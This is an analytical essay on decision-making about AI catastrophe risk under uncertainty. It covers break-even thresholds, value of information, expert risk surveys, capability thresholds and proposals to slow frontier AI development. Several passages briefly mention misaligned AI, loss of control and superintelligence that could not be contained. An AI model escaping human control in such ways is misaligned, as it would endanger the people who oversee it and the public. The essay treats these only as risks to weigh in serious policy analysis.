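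Mogensen and Thorstad find a good reason to ask whether options are acceptable instead of which is best. If a tax combined with a subsidy is best in 60% of cases and a tax alone is best in 40%, the combined policy wins. But if an official lists two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, they may split the 60%, so that the tax alone wins with 40%. Counting every policy that is good enough in a case avoids this if the standard is fixed in advance. Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" as low regret, which again lets irrelevant options affect the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

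### When the precaution is dangerous too

In the example so far, the safety measure could waste at most 1 unit. A real precaution might do much more harm. For example, a long delay to AI could leave people without AI-designed vaccines when a deadly pandemic arrives.

Suppose the researcher gives a weight of 1% to a scenario in which the measure creates a 90% chance of another catastrophe, also with a loss of 50 units. The expected gain from the measure falls only from 2.5 to 2.1, so she still adopts it. Under maxmin, she now rejects it. In the new worst case, the measure halves the AI risk to 45% but creates a 90% chance of the other catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 94.5%. Her expected loss is 48.3, compared with 45 if she does nothing.

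Minimax regret also now favours declining the measure. Her largest regret from adopting it is about 46 units, in the case where AI was safe all along and the delay was disastrous, while her largest regret from declining it is still 21.5. Smooth ambiguity aversion still favours adopting the measure, even in its strong form, because it weights the story at only 1%.

Supporters of the measure can answer with their own stories, such as one in which an AI catastrophe is certain without more time to prepare. A decision-maker who considers every story that nobody can refute will find one against every option. If each of those stories ends in certain extinction, the worst cases are all the same and maxmin gives no guidance. But if she leaves out the least plausible stories, she is using probabilities, which these rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

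Maxmin can also favour the existing policy for no good reason. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* considers a planner who knows how well the current policy works but knows only a range of possible values for the new one. The bottom of that range is always below the current policy's value, so under maxmin the planner keeps the current policy whatever the evidence shows. With AI, it isn't clear which policy counts as the familiar one, because continuing to build more capable systems is the usual practice but its consequences are as uncertain as those of stopping.

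Manski points out that decision theory assumes the decision maker can list every possible state of the world. None of the rules therefore protects against a danger that is missing from the list.

### Break-even analysis

Often nobody needs to settle the probability or choose between these rules. Break-even analysis works backwards from the decision, by asking how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. The threshold is the cost divided by the expected loss that the measure would prevent if the catastrophe were otherwise certain:

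p* = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the loss) = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 4%.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are above 4%, so people who disagree about which to report could still agree to adopt the measure. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and someone who trusts that figure would reject the measure. A disagreement about the probability affects this decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of 4%, so someone at 16.2% and someone at 90% would make the same choice.

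The researcher can also find the break-even weights. If she gave the middle model no weight, she would need to put only 4.3% on the pessimistic one to break even. Judging whether the pessimistic model is at least that plausible may be easier than estimating the overall risk.

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of the measure's effect. If the measure removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. If the measure might increase the risk, there may be no threshold.

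### When it pays to find out more

Break-even analysis requires only knowing which side of the threshold the mean is on, but deciding whether to investigate further requires the whole distribution, as Rheingans-Yoo's button example showed. Suppose the researcher could learn for certain which of her models is right before deciding. If the optimistic model were right, she would skip the measure and save 0.975 units. In the other two cases, she would make the same choice as before. The optimistic model has a 40% chance of being right, so the information is worth 0.39 units.

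If the measure cost 4 units instead of 1, the same information would be worth nearly five times as much. The threshold would be 16%, so at a mean of 14.0% she would decline the measure. If she learned that the pessimistic model was right, she would adopt it and gain 18.5 units. There is a 10% chance of that, so the information is worth 1.85 units.

Information is usually most valuable when the mean is near the threshold and the models disagree widely. Estimates of AI risk often meet both conditions, which is a good argument for funding research but a weaker one for waiting. Suppose that delaying the measure that costs 1 unit would lose part of its protection without reducing its cost. Waiting for a perfect answer would then be worthwhile only if less than about 11% of the protection were lost. Research on AI risk is unlikely to give a perfect answer, so the acceptable loss would be even smaller.

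### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The catastrophe in the example causes a loss of 50 units, however the probability is distributed. In other problems the size of the loss is also uncertain, and the expected loss may then have no limit.

Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds L units is 1/L, for every L above 1. A loss above 10 has a 10% chance, and a loss above 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If losses are capped at M, the expected loss is 1 + ln M. Each tenfold increase in M adds about 2.3 units, so the expected loss grows without limit as the cap rises. Ignoring the losses that seem too unlikely to matter therefore leaves out most of the total. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

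Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a model's structure can create a fat tail even when people learn from evidence correctly. Forecasters who have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary must allow for the variation being much larger than it looks, so they can't treat extreme outcomes as practically impossible, as they could if they knew the variation. In Weitzman's analysis, this uncertainty can matter more to climate policy than the rate at which economists discount future costs, which is usually a main point of dispute.

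The extreme version of the result is called the dismal theorem. In Nordhaus's (2010) summary, society's expected loss from unlikely catastrophes can be indefinitely large, and standard cost-benefit analysis then fails. He stresses that this holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on how strongly people dislike risk.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a probability of extinction, which can't exceed 100%. If someone puts a finite value on the people alive today, the expected loss is finite too. It becomes unlimited only if the value of what could be lost has no limit, for example because the person counts every future generation.

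Timothy Gowers calculated that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, which shows how large stakes can dominate a calculation even when the change in probability is small. Gowers agreed to advise an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal. Tsimerman thinks that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term, but that the problem needs everyone's help.

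The calculation assumes that the work would cut the risk by 0.1 points. If it had a 60% chance of doing so and a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved would fall from eight million to about 1.6 million. At even odds it would be zero. Eight million is so large that even a much less effective project would look worthwhile, which makes it tempting not to check whether the work affects the risk at all, or whether it lowers or raises it.

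A project that cut the risk by one in ten billion would save less than one life in expectation if we count only people alive today. Someone who also counts 10¹⁶ possible future people would credit it with saving a million. By that reasoning, almost any project with a story about how it might affect the distant future could outweigh almost any ordinary good.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But 10,000 independent dangers with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to a risk of about 1%, which a person who dismissed them one at a time would miss. Another response is to limit how much value any outcome can have, though people disagree about where the limit should be. Also, nobody can measure an effect of one in ten billion or tell which direction it goes in.

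This problem concerns very small probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a 5% risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to count distant generations to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that an argument based on those generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so a democratic government couldn't use it as a guide.

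### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount to spend while ignoring future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity.

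In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%.

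Since all of these inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, as well as the effectiveness of spending and the time available.

| Assumptions | Average of the best spending levels | Simulations in which the best level is zero | Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP |
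|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0% to 2%, no value on future generations | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same risk, with some value on future generations | 18.4% of GDP | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0% to 10%, no value on future generations | 20.7% of GDP | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones averages the best level of spending from each simulation. A government that doesn't know which simulation is right should instead work out the average net benefit of each level of spending and choose the level with the highest. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a project needs 10 units of spending to work at all, and is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. The best spending is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. The average of these is 5, which would buy nothing, while the level with the highest average net benefit is 10.

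The central figure has a bigger problem, because the plan costs about four times as much as it saves. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which expresses the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

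If we count all ten years and keep the rest of Jones's central assumptions, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulated averages are also too high because they don't count all ten years. But a country that valued future generations, or had cheaper ways of lowering the risk, could justify spending at lower risks.

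## How AI policy proposals work around an unresolved probability

Jones's calculation requires a probability of extinction and an estimate of how far spending would lower it. Most AI policy proposals include neither. Their designers measure smaller risks, respond to what AI systems can already do, look for policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, or try to gain time. These strategies still depend on probabilities, though often not on P(doom) itself.

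### Measuring smaller risks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, replace the question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe with questions about particular harms. Their method, which the research group SaferAI published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider area of risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
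2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a system reached a given score.
6. Combine their answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

For an AI system that scores above a certain level, a risk estimate might be a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit set in advance.

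In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cybercrime, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculate expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The annual damage is $50 million. If AI raised all four factors by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $253 million.

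Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in a meeting led by superforecasters and answered again. Each run of the simulation draws every factor from the same expert's ranges, so unlike Froolow's, it doesn't mix different people's views.

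The mean damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. The three-model example is skewed in the same way. A business that prepared only for a typical outcome would be underprepared on average. Extreme outcomes became more prominent as the assumed AI ability increased, because the experts were less sure what more capable systems would make possible.

Experts tended to give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, but some did so much more consistently than others. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with a mean of 0.38. A narrow range was therefore weak evidence that an expert agreed with the others, and nobody could check whether the group was right.

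For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the AI models', so results for the other scenarios may be too low. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

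*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list problems that remain unsolved. One is that the factors in a risk model affect one another. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most models treat such abilities as independent. The number of pairs that might be linked rises from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders keep adapting.

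Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to need several models, and think averaging the results may be the most defensible approach. Weather forecasters do this by giving more weight to models that have predicted well. Nobody can weight models of an AI catastrophe that way, so the weights would again depend on judgment. But models that give very different figures for annual damage might still rank three safeguards in the same order. That ranking would be more useful than an estimate of the risk, because it is enough for a government that can afford only one safeguard to choose between them.

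The most serious problem for a regulator is that no set of scenarios includes everything that could go wrong. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a government will tolerate a total risk of 1%, and its models' estimates add up to 0.4%. If the models cover less than 40% of the real risk, the total is over the limit. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from losing control of AI would expect coverage that low, because loss of control, unlike cyberattacks, has no past cases and no agreed list of steps. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but have done most of their testing on cybercrime.

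### Acting on what AI systems can do

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model could, for example, give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company adds specified safeguards or holds the model back. Nobody has to estimate how many people would try to make such a weapon.

A risk threshold limits the probability or expected size of a harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most decisions on tests for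 those capabilities. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use them more directly.

A company might decide that its model must not raise the annual chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points. It would then ask experts which capabilities could raise the chance by that much, and use their answers to set a capability threshold. If the experts were wrong, the threshold would be in the wrong place, but the company could still tell whether a model had crossed it.

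Laws can leave the probability out too. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law specifies the size of the harm but uses the word "plausibly" instead of giving a probability.

Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace one. A company that measures only capabilities doesn't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. The industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they don't fully understand the inner workings of the systems they train.

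Waiting for a threshold also works only if the warning comes in time. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 28% chance of appearing and would then cause a catastrophe half the time, for an overall risk of 14%. As in the earlier examples, the catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 units, and a measure that uses 1 unit would halve the risk. Adopting the measure now gives an expected loss of 4.5 units. Waiting until a test detects the capability gives 3.78 if the test never fails, because the measure is usually unnecessary. But if the test misses the capability more than about 22% of the time, waiting is worse. People who estimate a higher risk need more confidence in the test to justify waiting. If the capability had a 60% chance of appearing, for an overall risk of 30%, waiting would be worse if the test missed it more than about 6% of the time.

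In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a similar criticism of a stricter plan, under which a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to a driver heading for a cliff who waits until the edge is close before braking, even though the brakes may be weaker than expected. He adds that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he thinks auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models anyway.

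### What experts expect and what other industries tolerate

Before a company can set a capability threshold, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, indicate how far expert expectations might be from ordinary safety standards. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them the group's answers and reasons after each round. The experts estimated the probability of 24 kinds of harm over the next five years, each rating only the areas they knew. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses.

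If companies and governments carried on as they were, the mean probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it was still above 10% for five of them and at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | No additional precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
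| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many safety frameworks, and cite US guidelines for dams. Murray and colleagues note that American aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about one catastrophe every 416,000 hours, or 2,400 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough because the aviation limit applies to each aircraft, and thousands fly at once. But even if the experts' 10% estimate were ten times too high, the rate would still be about 230 times the aviation limit.

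These figures are estimates of catastrophic risk, not existential risk. Catastrophes here include a loss of $100 billion and some severe harms to democracy or privacy. For AI catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one probability. If each had exactly a 10% probability and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated.

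The researchers who ran the survey acknowledge that the experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. A sceptic can therefore reject the probabilities and still accept that a 10% risk would be intolerable. The survey is better evidence that many specialists think precautions would help than it is of how large the risk is. For dangerous capabilities and for competition, the experts expected practical precautions to reduce the risk by about ten percentage points, although each expert may have had different precautions in mind.

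### Measures that help under many models

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy, and they propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to make society more resilient to harms that nobody predicted. Protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI accidents and better defences against cyberattacks would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near.

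Narayanan and Kapoor admit that not every measure works this way. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, those companies would gain too much power, and many services would share the same weaknesses. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but might also make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They don't think a compromise can remove this conflict, and they choose resilience where it arises.

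The researcher with three models could test that choice. Suppose open release brings a gain of 1 unit under the optimistic and middle models but raises the risk from 90% to 95% under the pessimistic one, an average loss of 2.5 units. Open release is then a mistake if the pessimistic model deserves a weight of more than about 29%. She gives it 10%, so she would favour open release. If the gain were only a quarter of a unit, the threshold would drop to 9% and she would oppose open release. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need an exact probability, but their programme is based on the assumption that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely.

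The forecasting record partly supports both sides of this dispute. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but its economic effects have so far been small, as they would be if adoption were slow. Slow adoption is less reassuring to someone who thinks an AI system could become dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it.

Anthropic's plan, which it published in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), takes the pessimistic case more seriously. The plan has a different role for the company in each of the three scenarios that Chris Olah discussed:

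- If safety is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and Anthropic can concentrate on preventing misuse and spreading the benefits of AI.
- If safety is hard but achievable, the company's main job is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and get others to use them.
- If safety is close to impossible, the company should gather evidence of that and warn the world, so that governments can stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

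Anthropic says that signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though that case may be true until there is enough evidence against it. This plan works only if researchers can recognise the pessimistic case before a dangerous system exists and governments then respond. It also assumes that studying advanced systems by building them does more good than harm. Suppose Anthropic's work lowers the risk by five percentage points in the middle case, but speeds up AI and raises the risk by five points in the pessimistic case. The work would then do net harm if the pessimistic case is more likely than the middle one.

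In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Dario Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That would be true in the first two of Anthropic's scenarios, but in the third it wouldn't be enough for everyone to do their job well.

### Buying time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted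 time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. No incident had prompted the delay.

Delaying a company's training by six weeks may postpone dangerous AI by much less, because the company's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a long international slowdown, modelled the effects of this and other measures. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports most of the results, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for the computing cap.

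| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training one model by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days before doing so | About 2 months until the same point |
| Companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power | About a year until AI progress speeds up dramatically |

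The estimates are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The first also measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a powerful model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) likewise distinguishes the ability to hold AI back from progress on making it safe. A delay without such progress may only postpone the danger.

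Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes and how much harm it causes. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths. That is about 0.37% of the world's population, so counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. The researcher who puts the risk at 14.0% would support the delay if it removed 3% of that risk, while someone who accepted the median superforecaster's 0.38% would support it only if it removed nearly all of the risk. Counting years of life instead of deaths would make a delay easier to justify, since extinction would kill the young as well as the old.

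A delay could also increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position. He finds controlling the speed of progress more promising, but says nobody has worked out what that would mean in practice.

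Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China kept racing towards superintelligence, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

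Some opponents fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the forum user wolajacy (2026) argues that investors would leave, progress would stall, and humanity might never build superintelligence, an outcome he considers worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

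If never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, a pause would be a mistake whenever its chance of becoming permanent exceeded the reduction in extinction risk. For example, a pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would be a mistake if it cut extinction risk from 14% to 13%, but not if it cut the risk to 10%.
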